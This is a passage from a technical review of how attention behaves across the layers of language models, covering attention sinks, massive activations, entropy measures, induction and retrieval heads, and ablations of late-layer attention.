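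With five tokens of context, similarity to the full-context vector was clearly higher in the early layers. It fell gradually over about the first ten layers, then levelled off before rising slightly in the final layer. Keeping only the current token gave a much lower similarity even after the first layer, so the high early similarity is not only because each token's own embedding dominates its vector. Even with ten tokens, similarity was usually well below 1, and the team concluded that early layers specialise in local text only "softly".

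After the first layer, ten tokens of context were enough to almost fully reproduce the vectors of ordinary words and word fragments, but worked less well for very common words such as "the" and worst for punctuation. The Google DeepMind team suggests that the model must first join fragments to their neighbours, while a comma's meaning is clear from the start, so the model can already begin adding information about the preceding clause to the comma's vector.

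One objection is that the curves for five and ten tokens fall together from the first layer on. If early layers handled nearby text before distant text, the ten-token curve should stay high for longer. Its early fall suggests that text more than ten tokens back also enters mostly in the early layers. The team replies that five and ten tokens are both short distances, and that their claim concerns text about 100 tokens back. They didn't test contexts that long, so the experiment doesn't settle the disagreement.

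High cosine similarity in early layers is compatible with very broad attention, because the average of many unrelated vectors is short. Suppose the current token has a vector of length 1, and a head that attends to the whole text adds the average of 400 unrelated unit vectors. That average has length 0.05, so the token's vectors with and without it have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

Truncation also makes the head's output vector longer. An average over five tokens has length 0.45, nine times the earlier length, and this alone would lower the similarity to about 0.91. Part of the early drop may therefore come from the change in length rather than from a loss of useful information. Replacing the distant text with an unrelated passage of the same length would avoid this problem, because the head would still average over 400 tokens.

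## Why middle layers concentrate on the first token

In the middle layers, many heads resemble head B from the earlier examples, which put 90% of its attention weight on the first token. Su and colleagues cite a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. That token is often the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, so its meaning can't explain the attention it receives.

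### From a large activation to a large weight

In most current models, the sink begins with a massive activation, an extremely large value in a few coordinates of one token's vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this value forms in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer does nothing to its vector except multiply it by a fixed matrix. In trained models, this multiplication turns the vector toward one particular direction, which the feed-forward network of an early layer amplifies. For each affected coordinate k, the network's output is approximately

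outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the token's vector, s is the direction that triggers the amplification and λₖ is a large constant. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they all become large together.

The identity of the first token hardly matters. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, 98.4% to 99.9% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations at the first position, but they rarely did so later in the text. The main exceptions are full stops and line breaks, which can also develop them at later positions. In many early-layer heads, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, so their vectors are transformed in much the same way as the first token's.

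The residual stream then carries the large value to later layers. These layers add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, until a layer near the end adds a large value of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activation appears in layer 2 of 32 and disappears in layer 31. In Qwen3 8B, it lasts from layer 7 to the last two of the 36 layers.

These models use RMSNorm to rescale each vector of d numbers to length √d before computing queries, keys and values, so a long vector does not directly produce a high attention score. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers has the value 1,000 in two coordinates and 1 in all the others. After rescaling, the two large values are about 45 and the rest about 0.05. This leaves almost nothing specific to the token, and the two large values are nearly the same in every prompt.

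The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every text. In some heads, this key scores far higher than the others for most queries, which makes the first token a sink. Attention in the other heads depends more on content.

The first token's value vector is usually short, so a large weight on it adds little to the output. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to BOS, the first token, otherwise. In their example text, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

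### Why a resting place is useful

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head can't simply give every token a weight near zero. A token with a short value vector gets around this. With a for the weight on the first token, v₁ for its value vector and μ for the weighted average of the other value vectors:

output = a v₁ + (1 − a) μ ≈ (1 − a) μ

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats 1 − a as a gate on the head's output, and derives its value from the scores:

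1 − a = 1 / (1 + exp(s₁ − L)), with L = ln Σⱼ>₁ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the 999 other tokens all score 0, which makes L = 6.91. If the first token scores 11.5, it gets 99% of the weight and the gate is nearly closed. If one of the other tokens is relevant and scores 14 instead, it gets 92% and the first token drops to 8%. The head can therefore be idle for one query and active for the next without a separate switch.

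Without a sink, a head with nothing relevant to attend to would average the value vectors of the 999 irrelevant tokens and add whatever they have in common to the residual stream. Cunningham and Cirone found that the value vectors of ordinary tokens in Llama 3.1 8B have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The average of many such vectors of length 1 has a length of about √0.2, or 0.45. With 99% of the weight on a sink, the irrelevant tokens' contribution shrinks to about 0.0045.

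Cunningham and Cirone argue that the sink also actively suppresses this shared component. The sink's value vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, so it partly cancels them. When they gradually shrank this vector to zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's perplexity rose steadily. If the sink added almost nothing to the attention output, shrinking its value vector should have had little effect.

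The cancellation also means that a head can have its smallest output before all its weight is on the sink. The squared length of the output is

‖output‖² = a²‖v₁‖² + 2a(1 − a) v₁ · μ + (1 − a)²‖μ‖²

If v₁ has length 0.1, μ has length 0.45 and their dot product is −0.02, the output is shortest at a = 0.88, with a length of 0.08. At a = 1, its length is 0.10. Both lengths are far below μ's 0.45, so in this example the head is close to idle in either case.

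### Sink rates and the first token's vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how closely sinks follow massive activations in six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. They used all 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, and at each layer they recorded the sink rate with a threshold of 0.3, the length of the first token's vector, and a measure of how compressed the token vectors are.

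The first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first six layers, and sink rates rose to nearly 1. In each model, this happened at the same layer for every prompt. Gemma 7B was unusual because its vectors were long from the start, and it made the first token's vector longer than the others by shortening the others.

To compare the timing, the researchers correlated changes from one layer to the next. Changes in the first token's vector length had an average correlation of 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across models. Their correlation with an entropy measure that falls as compression increases was much stronger, at −0.9.

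Unlike attention entropy, that entropy is computed from a matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and it measures how evenly their squared length is spread over different directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long vector must make it low. If the first of 1,000 vectors has length 100 and each of the others has length 1, the first has a squared length of 10,000, while the others total 999. One direction then accounts for more than 90% of the total, even if the other 999 vectors haven't changed. Low matrix entropy in the middle layers therefore doesn't establish that the model has compressed the rest of the text.

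Other studies found an order of events consistent with massive activations causing sinks. In Llama 2 7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that attention to the first token and the length of that token's vector both jump at around layer 2. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared where the largest jumps occur in three models. The massive activation came two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama.

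### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the massive activation causes the attention sink by deleting the feed-forward network's contribution to the first token at the layers where the activation forms. In LLaMA3 8B, deleting it in the first layer alone kept the first token's vector no more than twice as long as the others. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to 0 throughout the model. Deleting the contributions at two layers of Qwen2 7B had a similar effect.

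In Pythia 410M, the same kind of intervention at three layers removed the compression but not the sinks. The researchers conclude that sinks may have different causes in different models.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* suggests normalisation as one possible reason. In models with RMSNorm and full RoPE, the sink depends on a few coordinates, so intervening on them can block it. GPT-2 and Pythia use the older LayerNorm, and their sinks depend on other parts of the model. But the experiment used only eight texts and held down only the three largest coordinates, so it could have missed a wider set of coordinates that matters in Pythia.

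Sun and colleagues found stronger evidence that sinks don't require massive activations. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing only the normalisation.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RMSNorm before each block | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Extra RMSNorm, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
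| An S-shaped function applied to each number separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The last model had the highest sink rate, although its largest activation was only 4% of the standard model's. These results are consistent with the LLaMA3 experiment, because a trained model can depend on a massive activation for its sinks even if a model that can't form one learns to create them another way.

Damaging the activation in a trained model can also greatly reduce its accuracy. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked the largest coordinates of the first token's vector in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, about the level of guessing. A milder mask, which weakened the sink without removing it, raised the average over five tests from 64.4% to 64.9%.

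### One originating layer, or several

Shi and colleagues argue that the massive activation first emerges in a single layer and that sinks appear in the next layer. They identified the layer where it emerges in ten models, including layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Most of the growth comes from that layer's feed-forward network, and the RMSNorm before the network affects how large the activation becomes.

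The result for Qwen3-8B matches that of Sun and colleagues. But in Qwen2.5-7B, Sun and colleagues found large contributions in layers 4 and 5, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the activation develop in several stages in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M. The activation therefore seems to originate in a single layer in many models, but not in all of them.

The location of the large activation in Llama 3.1 8B is harder to explain. Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6, but Cunningham and Cirone report sinks in layers 2 to 30 of the same model. In the closely related LLaMA3 8B, intervening in the first layer was enough to prevent both the activation and the sinks. Counting layers from 0 instead of 1 can't explain a gap this large. The activation may become large enough to create a sink before the layer where it grows most sharply.

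### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a more detailed example of how a model can build a sink. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, and each head adds a fixed vector b, the query bias, to every query. One part of the attention score is therefore b · kⱼ, where kⱼ is the key at position j. This part is the same whichever token is attending. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that it is much larger for the first position than for any other.

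Middle layers concentrate on the first token because the first feed-forward network turns the first position vector into a massive activation in three coordinates. In nearly all later layers, the key matrices convert those coordinates into a key that points in much the same direction as the query bias. Every query then gives the first token a higher score, regardless of the text.

The test of this explanation used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, with queries from the second half of each text in layers 4 to 11. Even attention would give the first token an average weight of 0.034.

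| Intervention | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position signals instead | 0.557 |
| Disconnect the three massive coordinates from the keys | 0.367 |
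| Disconnect three random coordinates from the keys | 0.563 |

The attention sink in GPT-2 comes from the first token's position, not its word. Swapping the processed position signals reduced the token's weight to what it would get if attention were spread evenly, while deleting its word embedding had almost no effect. The query bias explains only part of the sink, because the first token still got about seven times its even share without it.

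Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models have sinks even though they lack at least one of these parts. Many of them have no query bias, and researchers have found sinks in models without position encodings and in models without feed-forward networks. So the GPT-2 circuit can't be the general reason that sinks exist, though it explains how the sink forms in that model.

### Why training might favour sinks

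Barbero and colleagues think sinks protect models from over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging can make their vectors too similar to tell apart. If every head gives 80% of its weight to the first token, a step from one ordinary token to another carries at most 20% of the weight, and a path of three such steps carries at most 0.8%.

To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed BOS. But removing BOS may have damaged Gemma, so the wider spread isn't clear evidence of what the sink does in normal use. Removing it did damage their own small models, in one case raising the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

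The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the sink rate was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Among models of about 120 million parameters, those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common with longer training texts. Both results fit the theory, though a larger model might also have more sinks because more of its heads are not useful for a given token.

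According to Ran-Milo and colleagues, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* showed that sinks develop during pretraining, that their position depends on the loss and the data, and that they act like an extra score added to a key. These findings fit both the GPT-2 circuit and the gate calculation, but they don't establish whether sinks are useful because they limit over-mixing.

In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), researchers placed the same fixed token at a chosen position in every training text. The fixed token became the sink when it was at position 2, but the first token remained the sink when the fixed token was at about position 16 or later. A constant token near the start can therefore act as the sink even if it isn't first. The limit may exist because the causal mask hides a later token from all the queries before it.

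In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) propose that sinks are reference points that help a model keep its token vectors in a consistent coordinate system. They describe one main reference point in LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma, several weaker ones in Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2, and one at each end of the text in BERT. Unlike the over-mixing account, their proposal could explain why the number and location of sinks differ between model families.

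Their explanation of the first token's advantage in RoPE models is doubtful, however. They attribute it to the fact that RoPE doesn't rotate the first token. But attention scores under RoPE depend only on the distance between positions:

(Rᵢq) · (Rⱼk) = q · (Rⱼ₋ᵢk)

If the position numbers started at 100 instead of 0, RoPE would rotate the first token, but every attention score would stay the same. GPT-2, which doesn't use RoPE, also has a strong sink at the first position.

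The reference-point account also conflicts with the idea of an idle head. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that attending to the sink orients a token's vector in the shared coordinate system. A value vector near zero can do little to orient the token, but it is ideal for limiting over-mixing. Cunningham and Cirone's results fall between the two accounts, because the sink's value vector is short but its direction still affects the model's predictions.

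### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues combine these changes over depth into a three-phase theory. Their measurements and the functions they propose are easier to judge separately.

| Phase and depth | What they measured | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Mix, 0–20% | Broad attention and little weight on the first token | The model gathers context from across the text |
| Compress, 20–85% | A very long first-token vector, low matrix entropy and many sinks | The model stops most mixing and works on a compressed version of the text |
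| Refine, 85–100% | Vector lengths become similar, and more heads attend to the current or previous token | The model adjusts each token's vector for its next prediction |

In some models the first phase lasts only one layer. The other tokens' vectors start to grow at 40% to 60% of depth, well before the third phase begins. By the end, the first token's vector is less than 10 times as long as theirs, down from more than 1,000 times.

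The researchers tested the proposed functions by using the vectors from each layer for different tasks. Tasks that need a good summary of a text, such as classification and search, worked best with vectors from 25% to 75% of the model's depth. Next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with answers read directly from the intermediate vectors, stayed mostly flat until 40% to 60% of depth and then rose.

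The classification and search results fit the idea that the middle layers hold a useful summary. But multiple-choice accuracy begins to rise in the middle of the second phase, where the theory has no boundary. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward networks need several layers to process the compressed information. These task results don't establish that the massive activation causes the better summaries. A more direct test would be to remove the activation and check whether classification gets worse.

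### What low entropy means in these layers

A head with almost all its weight on the first token has very low attention entropy, but it is usually idle rather than selective. However, a high sink rate doesn't mean that most heads are idle, because a head usually counts as a sink if its average weight on the first token is above only 0.3. Across all layers of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than half the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.8.

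Entropy alone doesn't show how broadly a head attends to tokens other than the first. For a query that can attend to 1,000 tokens, a typical middle-layer mixing score of 0.35 corresponds to an entropy of 2.42 nats, if the score is a fraction of the maximum entropy. At that entropy, how broadly the head attends to the other 999 tokens depends on the first token's weight.

| Weight on the first token | Effective number of other tokens |
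|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 78 |
| 0.7 | 413 |

All four heads have the same entropy, but the head that puts 0.3 of its attention on the first token concentrates the rest on fairly few tokens, while the head that puts 0.7 there spreads the rest over very many.

Raw attention weights are also a poor guide to the first token's influence. Cunningham and Cirone found that in Llama 3.1 8B, attention weight explained only 8% of the variation in how much the first token contributed to the output, compared with 45% for other tokens.

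Cunningham and Cirone correct their entropies by leaving out the first token or by accounting for value-vector length, but they average the results over all layers and heads. Vig and Belinkov report entropies for each layer of GPT-2 with the first token excluded, but there seem to be no published layer-by-layer entropies with either correction for recent models. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in entropy after the first few layers would remain without the sink.

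## What sharp heads in later layers select

A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token has an entropy close to 0, whichever token that is. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". Different kinds of sharp head would attend from the final "Aunt" to different tokens.

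| Kind of head | Attends to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Idle head | The first token | Almost nothing |
| Self-attending head | The same "Aunt" | Information already at that position |
| Previous-token head | The comma before it | What the preceding token was |
| Induction head | "Sally" | A reason to predict "Sally" next |

Heads that retrieve a fact or an answer can be just as sharp. In this prompt the induction head retrieves the relevant token, but in other prompts that token often doesn't follow an earlier copy of the current one.

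### Positional heads near the end

According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, many heads in roughly the last 15% of layers attend to the current token or the one before it instead of the first token. In Pythia 410M, for example, they show a broad head in the first layer, a sink in layer 16 and a sharp positional head in layer 23, the last.

To tell sinks from self-attention, they compute a head's average weight on the first token, B, and the average weight that queries give themselves, D. The sink-versus-identity index is

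SVI = B / (B + D)

It is near 1 for a sink and near 0 for a self-attending head, but it means little when B + D is small, so the researchers plot the two values together. For idealised heads over 1,000 tokens they are:

| Every query attends to | SVI | B + D |
|---|---|---|
| The first token | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Itself | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Half to each | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The previous token | 0.67 | 0.003 |
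| All visible tokens evenly | 0.50 | 0.015 |

The previous-token head has a fairly high SVI only because its first two queries have to attend to the first token. Its B + D is negligible, as it is for a perfectly even head, so the index can't pick out previous-token heads. The evidence that these heads become common in late layers comes mainly from attention maps of individual heads.

The plots also suggest that sinks generally strengthen gradually with depth, while self-attending heads and heads that mix the two patterns appear from the middle layers onward. Gemma 7B also has self-attending heads in its early layers.

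A head that attends only to the current token multiplies that token's vector by a fixed matrix, much like an extra linear step in the feed-forward network, and takes nothing from the other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that such heads limit mixing between tokens, as attention sinks do, but also strengthen what the model has stored about the current token.

Other measurements place the change later or find a different pattern. Fu (2024) found that in a version of Llama 2 7B trained on long texts, attention in layers 0, 1 and 31 differed clearly from attention in layers 2 to 30. A boundary at 85% of depth would fall around layer 27, but in that model the change may be confined to the last layer. That fits the finding that Llama 2 7B keeps its massive activation until layer 31.

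Chen and colleagues found that entropy in Qwen3 and LLaMA models rises in the deep layers before a final drop. This rise is compatible with a shift to local attention. A head with 95% of its weight on the first token and the rest spread evenly over 999 others has an entropy of 0.54 nats, while one that divides its weight equally among the last five tokens has an entropy of 1.61 nats. If heads shifted their weight from the first token to a few nearby tokens, average entropy would therefore rise, and it would fall again if their weight then became concentrated on a single token.

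### Induction by token, sound and meaning

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) presented a tool for inspecting attention heads on ordinary text and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To find induction heads, they scored each head by its average attention weight on the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current token. They found induction heads at all depths. The early ones mostly matched identical tokens, while those from the middle layers on made looser matches.

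In poetry, one sharp head in the later layers matches rhyming words. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" hasn't appeared before. Other heads match translations, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. The induction score counts only exact token matches, so it underestimates how much induction the later layers do.

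To find out what a head matches on, the researchers split each token's vector into features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties such as "this token is a name". An attention score is a dot product, so it splits into one term for every pair of features. If the query token has features u_f with strengths a_f, and the key token has features u_g with strengths b_g, then, leaving out bias and error terms,

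score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (W_Q u_f) · (W_K u_g) / √d

For the poetry head, a large term pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies an ordinary line break, as in literal induction, so the loose matching affects only where the head attends.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key of "Sally", Claude stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, but in fewer than half as many when they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed. Other heads therefore probably compensate when some stop attending to "Sally".

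A sharp head can also have several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues describe an early head that joins the two pieces of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words such as "interpretability", and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Earlier work had identified it only as measuring line width. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, but for unexplained reasons the head attends strongly only up to 1986.

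### Heads that retrieve an answer

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, hid a short passage in a long document and asked the model to repeat it. They counted a head as retrieving at a given step if the token it weighted most heavily was in the passage and matched the token the model generated. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads retrieved at each step, but 238 did so at least once. Of the heads that retrieved at either of two consecutive steps, only 28% did so at both.

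This turnover matters for lists of retrieval heads. *DySCO* (2026) reports that under 5% of all heads are retrieval heads. That figure is reasonable for heads that retrieve often, but in Lin and colleagues' test 23% of heads retrieved at least once. When Lin and colleagues masked the heads active at each step, retrieval worsened far more than when they masked the same number of heads from a fixed list. The comparison favours the active heads, though, because they were selected after the researchers had seen which token the model was about to copy.

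The definition also covers only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that find relevant text to paraphrase it or reason about it. The definition doesn't require sharp attention either, since a head can give its top token 5% of the weight and still qualify.

Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku retrieve tokens by a property as general as being the correct answer. Kamath and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. Several heads attended to the right date because its tokens had a "correct answer" feature. Weakening that feature on the right date and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's answer.

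Luger and colleagues then examined one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It attended to content that the model had marked as relevant in some way, including in sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers. The features that mark relevance in these settings are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single broad function, though they checked only a handful of examples.

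The same head can retrieve information on some prompts and attend mostly to the first token on others. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies models that were given sentences labelled with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" and had to label a new sentence. Earlier heads stored each sentence's class at the label that followed it. Heads in later layers then compared the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copied the matching label. In Qwen3-4B, one of these later heads gave the first token only 21% of its weight when the labels repeated in a usable pattern, but 91% when every label was different, so a survey that used only prompts of the second kind would count it as a sink.

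Sharpness is also a poor guide to which heads are retrieving heads. When there were two classes, the sharpest of the roughly 90 retrieving heads gave 60% to 80% of their weight to matching labels, while others gave them only a few per cent. Disabling 20 of the retrieving heads lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads caused almost no change. No single retrieving head accounted for more than 0.09 nats.

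### An attended token that hides what matters

Luger and colleagues give an example of a sharp head whose target looks meaningless. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a middle-layer head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87.

The head often attends between things that belong to different groups. In 185 test sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country when only four did, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other cities 98% of the time. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.17 after subtracting averages. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, which lowers the attention score for the country's own cities.

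The researchers found that the later head attended to "a", which isn't a place, because it was responding to Zambia features in the vector there. An earlier head had written those features after attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10, and the median with the other 51 African countries was 0.27.

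An attention map would have shown only a sharp link between two unrelated words. The same problem affects the labels in Gao and Gao's experiment, where the class of a whole sentence is stored at "foo". A test that removes attention to a word in later layers may therefore also remove access to information from elsewhere in the text.

### Removing attention from the upper layers

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how much the upper layers need earlier tokens by changing 32-layer models in four ways, without retraining them. The first change froze the vectors of earlier tokens at a chosen layer but still let the current token attend to them. The second shuffled the numbers in those vectors, and the third replaced them with random numbers. The fourth skipped attention from the chosen layer upward. The table gives the point from which each change had little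 or no effect.

| Task and model | Freeze earlier tokens | Shuffle or randomise them | Skip attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Yi 6B | Top half | Top 30% | Much like shuffling |
| SQuAD (questions about a paragraph): Llama 2 7B | From layer 18–20 | From layer 25–27 | From layer 27 |
| SQuAD: Yi 6B | From layer 25 | Never fully | Never fully |
| SQuAD: Mistral 7B | From layer 30 | Never fully | Never fully |
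| News summaries: Yi 6B | Top layers | Top layers | Top layers |
| News summaries: Llama 2 7B | Top 30% | Clearly worse | Much like shuffling |
| News summaries: Mistral 7B | Slightly worse | Clearly worse | Much like shuffling |
| One-digit arithmetic: Llemma 7B | From layer 16 | Top 10% | Chance level |

The strong results for freezing show that earlier tokens seldom need further processing in the upper layers. They don't show that late attention is unnecessary, because the current token could still attend to everything. *Probe and Skip* (2026) similarly found that models lose little when deep attention layers stop updating almost all context tokens. *Accelerating Prefilling via Decoding-time Contribution Sparsity* (2025) found that attention among most prompt tokens in the last 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B had almost no influence on the first answer token.

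Skipping attention is the more direct test, but its results depend heavily on the model and task. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" in a question about Italy's capital. In the lower layers this changed the answer to Paris, but in the top third of layers the answer stayed Rome, because the information about the country had already reached the position where the model generates its answer.

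A newer experiment contradicts their suggestion that arithmetic was an exception because every number matters for the result. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) set the output of attention to zero in the upper layers of Llama 3 8B while the model added numbers of up to three digits. When this was done in layers 18 to 32, at least 99.9% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When layer 17 was included, accuracy fell to about zero.

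Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, had found nearly the same boundary with a different method. In the first 15 layers, they prevented tokens from exchanging information about the specific numbers in a three-number sum. They then let the final token attend to the whole problem for only two layers, and after that only to itself and the BOS token. Llama 3 8B still solved 99.5% of the problems it had solved without these restrictions. The two layers are 16 and 17 in Yan's numbering, which starts from 1. Five of their 64 heads were enough for 95.5% accuracy, and three of the five attended to the first, second and third number respectively.

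Llemma's failure therefore can't be a general property of arithmetic. Llemma solved only about 80% of the two-number problems and 50% of the three-number problems to begin with, whereas Yan tested only problems that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also skipped the normalisation before attention. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences in method from the effect of using a different model.

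Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to BOS severely damaged performance, but Yan removed all attention from layer 18 upward without harm. The results differ because blocking BOS makes idle heads active, while removing attention sets their output to zero, which keeps them idle.

The reduced version of Llama 3 failed almost completely on word problems and Python code. This is weak evidence for late attention, because restricting the first 15 layers could also have prevented the model from understanding the question.

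### Selection mostly comes before the last layers

The top quarter of a model's layers may hardly need access to the prompt if the model is fine-tuned to work without it. In *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026), Oh, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that generated tokens could attend to prompt tokens other than BOS only in the first 24 of 32 layers. The average score on 11 benchmarks was 51.2, compared with 51.4 for normal fine-tuning. With the cut-off at layer 16, it dropped to 45.4. Even with the cut-off at layer 24, the instruction-following score was somewhat lower, at 33.9 instead of 36.1.

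Late attention among the generated tokens mattered more. Also restricting each generated token to attend only to itself and BOS above layer 24 lowered the average from 51.2 to 47.2. The top layers therefore still use recent text, which fits a shift toward local attention better than a late search through the prompt.

Oh and colleagues also measured how selectively the generated tokens attend within the prompt. In the normally fine-tuned model, the entropy over prompt tokens was lowest in layers 13 to 15 for four of five groups of tasks, and in layer 3 for the fifth, coding. This entropy is a better guide to selection than the total entropy because it covers only the attention weight within the prompt.

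The table converts the main findings to depth, counting the first layer as 1.

| Kind of attention | Model | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Idle heads on the first token | Several | Mostly 20–85% |
| Literal induction, then looser matches | Claude 3.5 Haiku | All depths, looser from the middle |
| Most selective attention to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 41–47%, coding 9% |
| Heads that attend to the numbers in a sum | Llama 3 8B | 50–53% |
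| Heads that match a sentence's class | Qwen3-4B | 61–83% |
| The same | Llama 3.2 3B | 54–100% |
| Self-attending and previous-token heads | Several | 85–100%, some earlier |

The claim that late layers select relevant tokens is most accurate for layers from just before the middle to about four fifths of the way up. It fits the last 15% of layers poorly, because sharp attention there is often positional and models can sometimes do without attention to the prompt. The boundary depends on the task as well as the model. For example, Llama 3.2 3B has matching heads in its top layers.

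Multi-step problems may need attention to select information in later layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), masking attention in a model's upper layers had only a minor effect on recalling single facts. On questions that combine two facts, masking attention in the lower layers had almost no effect, which suggests that attention moves the necessary information in higher layers.

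Late heads can also contribute to an answer without attending mainly to relevant text. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, attention in the last six layers of Qwen3-4B directly supplied 0.66 nats of the correct label's 0.68-nat advantage. With ordinary words as labels, a search of the last eight layers found 37 further heads that affected the answer, and 35 of them attended mainly to the first token. Mamidanna and colleagues found two heads in Llama 3 8B whose outputs consistently pointed to the right sum, although their attention maps looked like ordinary attention sinks.

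The first token can't contain information about the text after it, so a head that attends mostly to the first token must get the answer from the other tokens it attends to. The current token can supply most of the head's output even with a small attention weight, because the first token's value vector is usually short. If earlier heads have already moved the answer to the current position, a head that seems inactive from its attention weights can still pass it on.

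## How architecture and training change the profile

Much of a model's depth profile depends on the layers at which the first token starts and stops attracting attention weight. In most models, the first token's massive activation is involved. Sun and colleagues identified the layers that create and cancel this activation in several Llama and Qwen models.

| Model | Layers | Activation appears | Activation disappears |
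|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layers 4–5 | Layers 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Layer 5 | Layers 45–48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layers 35–36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Layer 7 | Layer 40 |

The activation starts at 6% to 19% of depth and ends within the last four layers. In the three-phase theory, the change to local attention comes earlier, at 85% of depth. If local heads also become common at 85% in these models, the loss of the activation can't trigger them.

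### Position encoding and vector length

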